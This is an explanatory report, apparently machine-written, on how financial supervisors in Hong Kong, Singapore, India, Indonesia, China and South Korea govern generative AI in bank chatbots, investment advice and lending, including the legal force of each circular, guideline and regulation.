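# What Asian financial supervisors expect of generative AI in customer-facing services

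## Generative AI in customer service, advice and lending, and who supervises it

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or code based on patterns in its training data. Banks, brokers, insurers and lenders in Asia mostly use one kind, the large language model, which generates text. They use these models to answer customers' questions, help people choose investments and prepare loan decisions. These uses are customer-facing, meaning that the model's output reaches a customer or influences a decision about one. For example, a model's output can lead a lender to reject an application even if the applicant never sees it.

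Supervisors, the public authorities that license and oversee financial firms, already had rules for bank software when language models arrived. Most of that software followed instructions that a programmer could read line by line. Language models do not produce answers this way, and many of supervisors' concerns stem from that difference.

### How a language model answers a bank customer

Suppose a customer opens a bank's app and asks what it costs to send money to Australia. The language model behind the chat window computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. During training, developers adjusted billions of numerical settings until these probabilities fitted a vast quantity of existing text, then trained the model further to give helpful replies.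 That text probably included many fee schedules, most of them from other banks or out of date. The model does not hold a table of fees, so unless it is given the bank's current fees, it will produce a figure that looks like a bank fee but may be wrong.

The common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. Bank staff first split the bank's documents (fee schedules, product terms, help pages) into short passages and index them. When a customer asks a question, a search program finds the passages closest to it in meaning. The software then gives the model those passages, the question and standing instructions, such as to answer only from the passages and to refer the customer to staff if the passages don't contain the answer. The model generates its reply from this input, still token by token.

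Retrieval removes many errors but not all. The search may return last year's schedule or the one for business accounts. Even with the right page, the model may leave out the line about charges that the receiving bank deducts. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, counts that omission as a hallucination. Its circular to banks, *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), uses the term for output that seems realistic but is factually wrong, incomplete, missing important information or irrelevant to the context. This is much broader than the everyday sense of a model making something up. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Hong Kong Monetary Authority Issues Guidance on Gen-AI Use in Customer-Facing Applications* (2024), attributed hallucination to insufficient training data and to wrong assumptions or biases in the model.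 Those are real causes, but better data would not remove the problem, because the model produces likely text without a separate step to check whether it is true.

The answers also vary because the software usually picks among likely tokens partly at random, so two customers who ask the same question can get different wording and sometimes different content. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but a rephrased question or an earlier turn in the conversation will still change the probabilities, and a model can still repeat the same wrong answer. This makes a chatbot hard to test. If a chatbot gives the right fee 99 times in 100, a tester who asks it 20 questions has about a four in five chance of seeing no mistake. A bank that receives 50,000 such questions a month would send out about 500 wrong answers.

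Good test results also go out of date. Most of the generative applications that banks reported in 2024 to the HKMA's *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data* were off-the-shelf products from outside suppliers. When a supplier replaces a model with a newer version, the probabilities behind every answer change, including answers the bank has already checked. A bank can cause the same effect by rewording the model's standing instructions or reorganising its own documents. Even an unchanged model can become outdated as fees, products and customers change. The Reserve Bank of India's *FREE-AI Committee Report* (2025), which contains recommendations from a committee the central bank appointed, lists this kind of decay among the operational risks of AI and warns that automation can multiply a single fault across a large volume of transactions.

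### A fee, a fund and a loan

Three examples recur throughout. They differ in who sees the model's output, how serious a mistake would be and how easily anyone would notice it.

The fee chatbot answers questions such as the one about Australia. If it gives a figure that is too low, the customer pays more than expected, complains and perhaps gets the difference back. The sum is small, and the customer can check it against the next statement. The harm comes from repeated errors, and from questions where a missing condition matters more than the fee itself, such as the penalty for breaking a fixed deposit early. Banks have been moving towards this use with some care. HSBC (2025) reported that it had completed internal trials of real-time customer interaction in Hong Kong's generative AI sandbox, a supervised trial scheme that the HKMA runs with the technology hub Cyberport.

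The fund assistant suggests an investment, either directly to the customer or to a human adviser. HSBC (2026) described a tool of the second kind, which helps its relationship managers prepare for client meetings. An accurate answer can still harm the customer. For example, a model could describe a high-yield bond fund correctly and recommend it to a retired person who will need the money next year. Financial law in many places imposes a duty of suitability, which means recommending only products that fit the customer's circumstances, and a fluent answer is no evidence that the assistant has considered those circumstances. The loss may take years to appear, and by then the customer will find it hard to tell whether bad advice or a bad market caused it. The Indian committee was also concerned that firms using AI to increase engagement can nudge customers towards choices that do not serve them.

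Lenders have long scored borrowers with statistical models that generate no text, and many still do. They tend to use language models for work around the score, such as reading an applicant's bank statements, summarising them for a credit officer and drafting the letter of refusal. If the summary describes an irregular income as unstable, the officer may turn down a market trader who would have repaid. The applicant does not see the summary, so cannot check it. If the model makes the same mistake about everyone in that trade, or everyone who writes in a particular language, a whole group loses access to credit. The letter may also give plausible reasons that played no part in the decision. The Indian committee pointed out that biased models can deepen the exclusion of people already outside the formal financial system, and that it becomes hard to decide whether the lender, the model's developer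 or the data provider is liable.

### Who supervises

A financial supervisor licenses firms, sets conditions on how they operate, inspects them and can penalise those that fall short. Its work is partly prudential, which means making sure that a firm can withstand losses and pay what it owes, and partly about conduct, which means how the firm treats its customers. The fee chatbot and the fund assistant are mainly conduct matters. The loan model is both, since a bank that misjudges thousands of borrowers has treated them badly and misread its own risks. Supervisors often act through supervisory expectations, which are statements of what they will look for when they examine a firm, whether or not a law requires it.

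Some jurisdictions give all of this supervision to one body. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) oversees banks, insurers and securities firms, and Indonesia's Financial Services Authority (OJK) has a similarly broad remit. Others divide supervision by line of business, largely because banking, share dealing and insurance developed as separate trades under separate laws.

Hong Kong divides financial supervision among four bodies. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) explains in *Banking Stability* that it authorises licensed banks, restricted licence banks and deposit-taking companies, which it collectively calls authorized institutions. The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) supervises brokers, fund managers and investment advisers, and the Insurance Authority supervises insurers and the people who sell their policies. A fourth body oversees the city's compulsory pension schemes.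 In India, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) supervises banks and non-bank lenders, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) supervises the securities markets, and the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India (IRDAI) supervises insurers.

The division matters because a single chatbot conversation can fall under several supervisors. At a Hong Kong bank, the question about a transfer fee falls under the HKMA. If the customer then asks where to invest the savings, the conversation moves into securities advice, for which the bank needs registration with the SFC, although HKMA staff do the day-to-day supervision. If the reply mentions a savings plan with life cover, the Insurance Authority also has an interest. For the loan model, the supervisor depends on the type of lender and the jurisdiction. A Hong Kong money lender that takes no deposits is licensed under a separate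 ordinance and does not answer to the HKMA, whereas in India the RBI supervises such finance companies as well as banks.

### How widely firms use it

Supervisors and their research institutes have produced most of the useful figures on adoption, but they have counted different things, and few of the figures cover customer-facing uses separately.

The HKMA's survey of May 2024, now dated, covered 28 authorized institutions that mainly serve retail customers. Three quarters of them were using, or planned to use, big data analytics and AI of any kind, and 39% (11 institutions) were using, or planned to use, generative AI. In the broader category, banks reported 12 uses in customer chatbots and eight in credit assessment. For generative AI, they reported ten uses in summarising and translating, four in coding, and two each in internal chatbots, sales materials and drafting replies to customers.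 The list includes no generative chatbots for customers, which suggests that bank chatbots in early 2024 were overwhelmingly of the older, scripted or predictive kind.

India's figures come from two surveys that the RBI ran for the FREE-AI committee in the first half of 2025. The RBI's supervision department surveyed 612 supervised entities, which held close to 90% of the sector's assets, and found that 127 (20.8%) were using or developing AI. That share understates how many Indian customers encounter AI, because a small co-operative bank counts as much as a national one. The smallest tier of urban co-operative banks reported no AI, while larger banks used more, mostly simple rule-based models. Of the 583 applications in use or development, 15.6% were for customer support, the most common purpose, and 13.7% were for credit underwriting.

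The RBI's fintech department questioned 76 banks, finance companies and technology firms in more depth, and then interviewed technology or digital chiefs at 55 of them. It found that 67% were exploring at least one use of generative AI. The interviews showed that most projects were small experiments, such as internal chatbots and basic customer support. Firms were reluctant to offer financial services through the technology because of sensitive data, bias and answers they could not explain. Among the 127 entities with AI of any kind, only 28% kept a human in the loop, meaning that a person controls the decision or checks the output before it takes effect, and only 21% monitored their data or models for drift.

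The newest figures are from Hong Kong. The Hong Kong Academy of Finance's *Report on “Financial Services in the Era of Generative AI”* (April 2025) presented a survey by its research arm, the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research. Three quarters of the firms surveyed had some involvement with generative AI, and the institute expected the share to reach 87% within three to five years. Its next survey, carried out between January and July 2026, put the share at 90%, according to 东方财富网's *香港金融服务业人工智能应用* (2026). The rise is striking even allowing for loose definitions. The 75% included firms that were only exploring where to invest, as Fintech News Hong Kong noted, and the 90% includes firms that only plan to use the technology.

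The institute's 2026 survey also covered AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps with limited human direction. It found that 13% of firms already used them and a further 56% planned to. The SFC's first survey of AI, from July and August 2026, found much higher use, with 30% of respondents having agents in their operations and another 25% running pilots, as 智通财经 reported in *香港证监会：人工智能应用日益普及 负责任的规模化发展仍具挑战* (2026). The gap is probably because the institute surveyed the financial industry at large, while the SFC surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed affiliates in the city. If the SFC's percentages are shares of the 20 groups, which would explain why they are all multiples of five, then 30% means six groups.

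Those groups used agents mainly to retrieve data, draft content, write software and run internal workflows, with some activity related to trading. Customer service was not among the main uses, but that may soon change, since 95% of respondents expected to speed up their deployment of AI over the following 12 months and 90% had already connected AI tools to their internal systems. *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (Cheng, 2026) reported that 30 financial institutions were preparing in August 2026 to test 36 uses of agents, some in customer experience. The SFC's head of intermediaries told Now財經台, in *【證監調查】30%機構已用代理型AI 95%料未來1年加快應用*, that the commission was considering how investor protection should change when AI is involved in selling, opening accounts and giving advice.

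Hong Kong is a large and well-supervised financial centre, so its figures should not be used to represent Asia as a whole. As a rough comparison, a worldwide survey found that more than 80% of financial firms were adopting AI to some degree and 52% were at least experimenting with agents (Cambridge Judge Business School, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, 2026). So far, AI had made firms more efficient but had not changed how they did business.

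Customers seem more ready to accept the fee chatbot than the other two. *調查顯示四成銀行客接受AI處理簡單查詢* (李, 2026) describes a Hong Kong Institute of Bankers survey in which 41% of bank customers accepted AI for simple questions but wanted a person for complicated ones. More than half had nevertheless used AI to help plan their finances. Some of that help may well have come from public chatbots, which no bank had set up or checked.

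## Rules and guidance in Singapore, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, and their legal force

Supervisors in all four jurisdictions have published documents about AI, but few of these create legal duties. A Singapore bank commits no offence by ignoring MAS's AI guidelines, but an Indian stockbroker is legally responsible for what its chatbot tells a client, even if a software company built the chatbot. A firm therefore has to look at the type of document as well as its wording to know what it must do and what could happen if it doesn't.

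### From statute to committee report

Statutes, which legislatures pass and courts apply, have the greatest force. The financial statutes in these four jurisdictions contain little or nothing about generative AI, but they give supervisors their powers, and the duties they already impose apply whatever tool a firm uses. For example, Singapore's Financial Advisers Act, passed in 2001, requires an adviser to have a reasonable basis for recommending an investment to a client who can be expected to rely on the advice. That duty covers the fund assistant.

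A statute often lets a supervisor or minister set detailed rules by regulation. A regulation binds everyone it covers, and breaking it can bring a penalty. Supervisors can also give binding instructions to the firms they license. A licence condition applies to one firm, while a notice in Singapore or a direction in India can apply to every bank in the country.

Guidelines and most circulars have less force. They set out what the supervisor expects, and a breach is not in itself an offence. But supervisors have to judge whether a firm is well run, and they have reason to doubt it if the firm disregards their published expectations. Industry codes, handbooks and committee reports have the least force. An industry association may discipline a member that breaks its code, but a committee report is only advice, usually to the supervisor that asked for it.

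A document's name is a poor guide to its legal force. In Singapore, a MAS circular has no legal effect and carries less weight than a guideline. In Hong Kong, the HKMA and the SFC usually tell firms what they expect through circulars, which firms take very seriously. In Indonesia, OJK uses circular letters to set out the detail of its regulations, so those letters are closer to binding rules. The word "code" can likewise mean either a supervisor's standard for licensed firms or an industry body's ethical principles.

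The table runs roughly from the most binding document to the least.

| Document | Issuer and date | Firms covered | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on responsibility for AI (regulation 16C and parallel rules) | SEBI, February 2025 | Brokers, advisers and others that SEBI regulates, including stock exchanges | Regulation | 10 February 2025 |
| Regulation 22 of 2023 on consumer protection | OJK, December 2023 | Financial services firms under OJK | Regulation, not specific to AI | December 2023 |
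| Regulation 11 of 2022 on bank IT | OJK, July 2022 | Commercial banks | Regulation, not specific to AI | October 2022 |
| Circular on consumer protection and generative AI | HKMA, August 2024 | Authorized institutions | Circular, backed by the criteria for authorisation | On issue |
| Circular on generative AI language models | SFC, November 2024 | Licensed corporations | Circular, backed by the Code of Conduct and the fitness test | On issue |
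| Guidelines on AI Risk Management | MAS, 7 October 2026 | All financial institutions | Guidelines | 7 October 2027 and 7 October 2028 |
| AI governance guide for banks | OJK, April 2025 | Banks | Guidance | On publication |
| FEAT principles | MAS, November 2018 | Firms using AI in financial products and services | Voluntary principles | On publication |
| AI code of ethics for fintech | OJK and industry associations, 2023 | Fintech firms | Voluntary code | On publication |
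| Draft guidance on model risk | RBI, June 2026 | Banks, finance companies and other RBI-regulated firms | Consultation draft | None until final |
| FREE-AI report | Committee appointed by the RBI, August 2025 | Written with RBI-regulated firms in mind | Committee report | None |

### Singapore: from principles to guidelines

MAS published its 14 principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT) in November 2018, four years before ChatGPT appeared. Under them, a firm should be able to justify any systematic disadvantage that its AI causes to a group of people. It should also give people a way to ask about decisions made with AI and appeal against them, and hold those decisions to at least the ethical standard it applies to human ones. The principles suit the loan model better than the fee chatbot, because MAS and the firms that helped it were thinking mainly of software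 that scores or sorts people, rather than programs that might write a plausible but false sentence about a transfer fee.

MAS first took up that problem with industry by launching Project MindForge to study generative AI with financial firms, according to *From principles to practice* by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The first phase ended in November 2023 with a risk framework. The second added insurers and capital markets companies and produced a toolkit in March 2026. A consortium of 24 members developed the toolkit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Its central part is a handbook with 17 "considerations", each with suggested practices. Compliance officers can use the handbook to see how other firms do the work, but a firm that reaches the same result by another method breaks no rules.

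The Guidelines began as a consultation paper on 13 November 2025. According to its announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), MAS proposed that they cover all financial institutions and set expectations in four areas. The first was oversight by the board and senior management. The second was the firm's system for managing AI risk, which in the draft included a list of every use of AI and a rating of the harm each could do. The third was controls over each AI system from design to retirement, including testing, human oversight, explanation and checks on outside suppliers. The fourth was capability, meaning competent staff and suitable technology.

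The consultation closed on 31 January 2026. When MAS issued the final text on 7 October 2026, it said respondents had given "strong support" to a principles-based approach proportionate to risk, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026). The final Guidelines cover all financial institutions and every form of AI, including agents. Each institution decides how to meet the expectations, given the nature and scale of its AI use. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) listed proportionality among the key expectations, alongside oversight with clear accountability and the management of life-cycle risks and third-party AI. A small insurance broker that uses a chatbot to draft emails therefore has less to do than a bank whose chatbot answers a million customers.

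The biggest known change from the draft is the timing. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period, as the law firm Linklaters reported during the consultation. The final text gives firms until 7 October 2027 to meet Sections 3 and 4, and until 7 October 2028 for Sections 5 and 6. Digital Policy Alert describes Sections 3 and 4 as covering oversight and risk management systems, and Sections 5 and 6 as covering life cycle controls and capability.

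The later date matters more to customers. By October 2027 a bank should have someone in charge of AI risk and a working system for managing it, but the controls that directly affect what the fee chatbot says, such as testing before release, belong to the life cycle and so fall into the second year. A bank could therefore identify its fund assistant as a serious risk, go up to 12 months without the controls MAS expects for it, and still be on schedule. There is a practical reason for this order, since a firm cannot match controls to risks it has not yet listed and rated. The delay applies only to the Guidelines. The Financial Advisers Act and MAS's binding notices apply throughout, so a bank that recommends an unsuitable fund in early 2028 cannot use the transition period as a defence.

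One topic remains open. MAS intends to consult again in 2027 on what further guidance firms would find useful for AI agents.

### What MAS can do when a firm ignores guidelines

Hogan Lovells called the contents of the draft and the handbook non-binding recommendations, but thought they were likely to feature in MAS's routine inspections. Both points are right, and guidelines carry weight because inspections are likely to cover them.

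MAS guidelines have no statutory force, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *Consequences of regulatory breach*, which deals with cloud outsourcing. Contravening them is not a crime and does not lead to a civil penalty, but how well a firm observes them can affect MAS's overall assessment of the firm's risk. If MAS is not satisfied, it may require the firm to take further measures to fix the weakness. In an outsourcing case, it may also contact the firm's supervisors in other countries, or require the firm to change the arrangement or bring the service back in-house. These outsourcing powers could be useful for bank chatbots, since many run on a supplier's model, although Baker McKenzie was describing the outsourcing guidelines and not the AI ones.

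Contravening a notice, such as the one on technology risk management, is a criminal offence. According to Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?*, contravening a regulation or direction is also a criminal offence.

MAS can also turn an expectation into a legal duty for a particular firm. Section 3 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2022, as reproduced by the legal database LawPlayer, lets MAS make recommendations to financial institutions where it thinks the public interest requires them, and issue directions to make sure that firms carry them out. If inspectors found that nobody at a bank retests its fee chatbot when the supplier replaces the model, MAS would probably start by asking the bank to fix the gap. If the bank delayed, MAS could recommend specific tests and then direct the bank to run them. The bank would then be legally required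 to do so, and refusal would be an offence. MAS could also write the expectation into a notice for every bank, as it has done with parts of its policy on technology risk.

Few firms are likely to ignore guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS). A bank needs MAS's goodwill when it wants to launch a product, appoint a chief executive or buy a competitor, and a poor risk assessment makes all of these harder. Guidelines have less influence on small firms that never ask MAS for anything and on firms that MAS seldom inspects.

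### Hong Kong: circulars that draw on the licence

Hong Kong has no AI statute for finance. The government's October 2024 policy statement on the responsible use of AI in the financial market gives a general direction but imposes no duties on firms. Supervisors state their practical expectations in circulars.

The HKMA sent banks two circulars on AI in November 2019, one on governing the technology and the other on consumer protection. The second set out four principles: governance and accountability, fairness, transparency and disclosure, and data privacy and protection. The August 2024 circular, which defines hallucination broadly, applied these principles to generative AI in customer-facing services. It went to all authorized institutions and set no later date for taking effect. In October 2026 the HKMA added a framework called ART.

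These circulars draw their force from the Banking Ordinance. A bank must meet minimum criteria to obtain authorisation, and must keep meeting them for as long as it operates. One requires adequate systems of control. Another requires the bank to conduct its business with integrity, prudence and professional competence, and in a way that does not harm depositors' interests. Both criteria are broad enough to cover a chatbot but don't specify what a bank should do about one, so the circulars supply that detail.

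If a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong transfer fee for months and nobody notices, the HKMA can say that the bank's systems of control are inadequate and use the circular to show what it regards as adequate. It does not need to argue that the bank broke the circular. It can then write to the board, demand an independent report, lower its confidential rating of the bank or attach conditions to the authorisation. In an extreme case it can revoke the authorisation, though a faulty chatbot would hardly justify that on its own. The Banking Ordinance does not give the HKMA a general power to fine a bank for departing from a circular, so its influence comes mostly from continuous supervision.

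The SFC addresses generative AI through its conduct rules. On 12 November 2024 it sent the firms it licenses ("licensed corporations") a circular on generative AI language models. The circular took effect the same day, although the SFC promised to be pragmatic with firms that needed time to adapt. The circular is backed by the SFC's Code of Conduct, whose general principles require firms to act honestly and fairly, with skill, care and diligence, and in the best interests of their clients. Senior managers bear the main responsibility for a firm's standards.

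The Code is not law either. Under the Securities and Futures Ordinance, failing to follow the Code does not by itself make a firm liable in court, but a court can take the Code into account as evidence. The SFC must also consider its published codes and guidelines before deciding that a firm's conduct has harmed investors' interests, which is one of the grounds for finding misconduct.

The fitness-and-properness test is the last link between the circular and a penalty. The SFC may license only a firm that it considers fit and proper, and the firm must remain so to keep its licence. The test includes whether the firm can do its business competently, honestly and fairly. So if a broker launches a fund assistant without the checks that the circular describes, the SFC can treat the omission as a lack of care under the Code, and the lack of care as a sign that the broker is not fit and proper.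 The ordinance then allows the SFC to reprimand or fine the broker, or to suspend or revoke its licence. An SFC circular therefore has more practical force than a MAS guideline, although neither is law.

The Code covers both licensed corporations and banks registered with the SFC, but the November 2024 circular is addressed to licensed corporations. A bank's fund assistant therefore falls under the Code and the HKMA's circulars, while the same assistant at a broker falls under the Code and the SFC's circular. The two supervisors' expectations overlap a good deal.

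Circulars are also quick. Hong Kong's supervisors had expectations for generative AI in force by the end of 2024, whereas MAS took nearly 11 months to move from its consultation paper to its final Guidelines, and then gave firms at least another year to prepare. But a supervisor can issue a circular without a full public consultation, so firms may have less chance to point out expectations they cannot meet.

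### India: a short binding rule and a long advisory report

SEBI has the only binding rule in the table that deals specifically with AI. Before 2025, it required firms to report their use of AI and machine learning but had not settled who was responsible for the results. It published a consultation paper in November 2024, and its board approved the proposal the following month, according to the law firm Fox Mandal. SEBI notified the change on 6 February 2025, and it took effect on 10 February, according to the legal publisher SCC Online (2025).

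The rule is regulation 16C of SEBI's regulations on intermediaries. It applies to any person SEBI regulates who uses AI or machine learning tools, whether that person designed them or bought them from a technology supplier, and whatever the scale of use, as the text published by TaxGuru shows. That person is solely responsible for three things:

- the privacy, security and integrity of investors' and stakeholders' data
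- the output of the tools that it relies on or deals with
- compliance with the law

SEBI's board paper, *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, proposed matching changes to two other sets of regulations, so that stock exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories would carry the same responsibility. A parallel provision, numbered 39B in TaxGuru's text, covers exchanges and clearing corporations.

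If a stockbroker's fund assistant runs on a model from a large AI company and tells a client that a fund has no exit charge when it has one, the broker is responsible for the output. SEBI does not have to work out whether the model, the search program or an old document caused the mistake. The broker may be able to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract, but it remains responsible to SEBI.

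SEBI's rule does not specify how a broker should test the assistant, when to involve a person or what to tell clients about the use of AI. MAS's Guidelines set out extensive expectations but carry no direct penalty. It is hard to say which protects a customer better. SEBI's rule gives a broker a strong reason to prevent errors, but the broker must work out how, and a supervisor can use such a rule only after a problem has been discovered. A firm that reads a detailed guideline can avoid mistakes it would not have thought of.

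In June 2025, SEBI consulted on more detailed guidelines for the responsible use of AI and machine learning in the securities markets. It proposed standards for governance, disclosure to investors, testing, fairness and data security, with lighter treatment for tools that firms use only internally. These proposals do not bind brokers unless SEBI adopts them, but Regulation 16C applies regardless.

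The RBI set up a committee on the Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI) on 26 December 2024, led by Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay. The committee's report contains seven guiding principles and 26 recommendations. According to the magazine Outlook Money, the recommendations cover infrastructure, policy, skills, governance and protection.

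About half of the committee's programme encourages AI. It recommended shared digital infrastructure, home-grown models and a sandbox for AI innovation, and one of its principles puts innovation ahead of restraint. The other half aims to limit harm. Boards should approve an AI policy, and firms should have consumer protection and audit arrangements designed for AI, as Law.asia's *RBI issues FREE-AI framework as roadmap for finance sector* explains. The committee also wanted supervisors to be lenient about a first mistake by a firm that had taken proper precautions, though the firm would remain liable for the customer's loss. It reasoned that a probabilistic model will sometimes fail even when used carefully.

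The RBI's publication of the committee's report did not make its recommendations binding, so a bank did not break an RBI rule by lacking a board-approved AI policy in September 2025. The Reserve Bank of India's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025), a press release dated 13 August 2025, stated that the committee had submitted its report and that the RBI was placing it on its website. The headline of the Law.asia article nevertheless described the RBI as issuing a framework, and much of the press coverage gave a similar impression.

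However, a bank could break other rules. The RBI issues binding directions to banks under the Banking Regulation Act and to finance companies under the Reserve Bank of India Act. Under its 2023 directions on outsourcing IT services, a bank remains responsible for what its suppliers do, including when they provide a chatbot.

On 24 June 2026, ten months after the report, the RBI moved towards rules on AI itself by releasing draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management. The draft treats any quantitative method that a firm uses in its decisions as a model, including traditional credit scores. It covers third-party models and models that use AI because weak control over them could expose firms to financial, operational, compliance and reputational risks (Reserve Bank of India, 2026). According to the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, the draft includes responsibilities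 for boards, stricter controls for riskier models, explanation and human oversight of AI models, accountability for suppliers, and mandatory disclosure to customers when AI drives a financial decision (DSCI, 2026). The disclosure requirement would be new for loan applicants, who at present may never learn that a model contributed to a refusal.

The draft would apply to commercial banks (including foreign ones), small finance banks and most other institutions the RBI regulates. DSCI's *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that for these firms "the era of informal AI adoption is over". That conclusion was premature, because the RBI was still taking comments until 24 July 2026. The text's legal force also depends on its final form. It is titled "Guidance", but the RBI's consultation page lists it under "Draft Directions". Banks will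 have to comply if the RBI issues the final version as directions under its statutory powers, whereas the same text issued as guidance would be closer in legal force to MAS's Guidelines.

### Indonesia: soft guidance on hard rules

In Indonesia, OJK's documents on AI are voluntary, but the underlying general regulations are binding. A firm that ignores the AI guidance can therefore still face a penalty under those regulations for what its AI does.

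The first AI document was for fintech companies, which lend, advise or broker financial products mostly through apps. In 2023 OJK and the industry's associations, including those of the online lenders, published a code of ethics for responsible and trustworthy AI. The code starts from Pancasila, the five founding principles of the Indonesian state, and adds that AI should be beneficial, fair and accountable, transparent and explicable, and robust and secure. Like the FEAT principles, it sets out values and lets firms decide how to meet them. The associations can press their members to follow the code, but companies outside them have less reason to.

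OJK launched a separate guide for banks, *Tata Kelola Kecerdasan Artifisial Perbankan Indonesia* (AI governance for Indonesian banking), on 29 April 2025. It is much more like a manual than the fintech code is. It covers an AI system from planning and development to use and monitoring, and treats AI as a matter for the bank's leadership and risk managers as well as its engineers. Human oversight is one of its main themes. OJK presented it as guidance to help banks adopt AI prudently, so its status is about the same as that of the MAS handbook, though it has slightly more authority because the supervisor itself wrote it.

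Two OJK regulations impose the binding duties. Regulation 11 of 2022, on the use of information technology by commercial banks, requires a bank to govern its technology, manage the risks and protect its data. It also keeps the bank responsible when an outside supplier provides the system. The regulation applies regardless of the type of software, so it covers a language model that answers customers as well as the bank's payment system.

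Regulation 22 of 2023, on consumer protection, applies to financial services firms generally, including the online lenders. It requires them to give customers information that is clear, accurate, honest and not misleading. It also makes a firm responsible for customers' losses caused by the errors or negligence of its directors, staff or third parties acting for it.

If the fee chatbot tells an Indonesian customer that a transfer to Australia is free, the bank has given inaccurate information, and the customer can cite Regulation 22 without mentioning AI. Compensation is slightly more complicated, because the regulation covers the faults of people and companies, not software. The customer would probably argue that the bank was negligent in how it set up or checked the chatbot. The 2025 guide could then matter, because a bank that had ignored it would find it harder to show that it had taken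 care.

Loan applicants can also look to Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022, which is not specific to finance. It gives people a right to object to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal consequences or a significant effect on them. A loan refusal issued by a model without human review could well qualify. If a credit officer reads the model's summary and signs the refusal, the lender can argue that the decision was not solely automated, even if the officer spent only a few seconds on it.

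## Rules and guidance in China, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and the rest of Southeast Asia

Indonesia's data protection law applies to banks' loan models, although it doesn't mention banks. Mainland China, South Korea and Vietnam go further, with general rules on AI that banks must follow like any other company. Japan and Taiwan have also passed AI laws, but these mostly direct the government's own work, so financial supervisors there rely on guidance and older financial law. In Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines, the central banks have taken the lead.

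A general AI law does not necessarily protect bank customers better than guidance does. Legislators were usually concerned with harmful content or basic rights, not errors such as a wrong transfer fee, and a binding duty has little effect while nobody enforces it.

### Mainland China: a filing system built for public content

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including companies, such as banks, that use another firm's model through a programming interface. They do not apply to companies that use the technology only internally.

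A chatbot that answers questions about fees in a bank's app almost certainly serves the public, and so does a fund assistant that talks to customers directly. A fund assistant that only briefs the bank's advisers does not, nor does a model that summarises loan applications for credit officers. The measures therefore apply to the fee chatbot, where a single mistake does the least harm, but not to the loan model, where a mistake can lead the bank to refuse an applicant a loan.

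Under China's measures on generative AI, a provider is responsible for the content its service generates. It must take effective steps to make answers more accurate and reliable, protect what users type and handle complaints. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter. Separate rules require labels on AI-generated content. Officials penalize violations of the measures under the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, officials can issue a warning, order a correction or suspend the service.

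A service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities" must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The phrase is vague, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has read it broadly, so even a chatbot that answers only questions about fees may be covered. A company that offers its own model files it through the provincial internet office, which passes the case to the CAC. If a company's application calls a model that someone else has filed, the company can register the application with the local office, which is quicker. The CAC counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications at the end of 2024. For most banks the cautious course is to build on a filed model and register the chatbot, which in effect means using a Chinese model.

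Filing a chatbot in China does little to establish that it quotes fees correctly. Under the technical requirements that the country's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, a provider's testers had to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. Most of the risks the requirements listed concerned political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and privacy, so a chatbot could pass and still quote an outdated fee for an overseas transfer.

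The financial regulators fill some of this gap. The National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), which supervises banks and insurers, issued data security measures in December 2024 that require these firms to manage their AI models centrally and make them verifiable, auditable and traceable. Firms must also have a plan to keep operating if they have to switch an AI system off. Rules from 2020 forbid banks to outsource the management of their risk models for online loans. These duties cover internal systems, so they apply to the loan model that the CAC's measures don't cover.

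In June 2026 the NFRA added guidance specifically on AI. Its *Guiding Opinions on the Secure Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contain 32 measures in seven areas: governance, development and use, data, computing power, risk management, skills, and support and supervision. *Nation promotes safe AI adoption in finance* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the NFRA wants banks and insurers to manage AI in tiers according to risk. Guiding opinions rank below formal rules, and a customer could hardly sue a bank for breaching them. But the NFRA inspects the same firms and can penalise imprudent operation under the banking supervision law, so a Chinese bank has at least as much reason to follow them as a Singapore bank has to follow the MAS Guidelines. The opinions do not cover brokers, which the China Securities Regulatory Commission regulates.

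### South Korea: binding duties and postponed fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers companies in every industry, and the Ministry of Science and ICT enforces it. The law firm Shin & Kim explains that the Act distinguishes developers, who make and provide AI, from deployers, who use a developer's AI to provide a product or service. A bank that uses a supplier's model in its chatbot is a deployer, and it must tell users in advance that the service uses generative AI and label the output.

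Heavier duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that the category also includes credit evaluation and that companies must put such systems under human oversight. Companies must also manage risks, protect users, prepare explanations and keep records.

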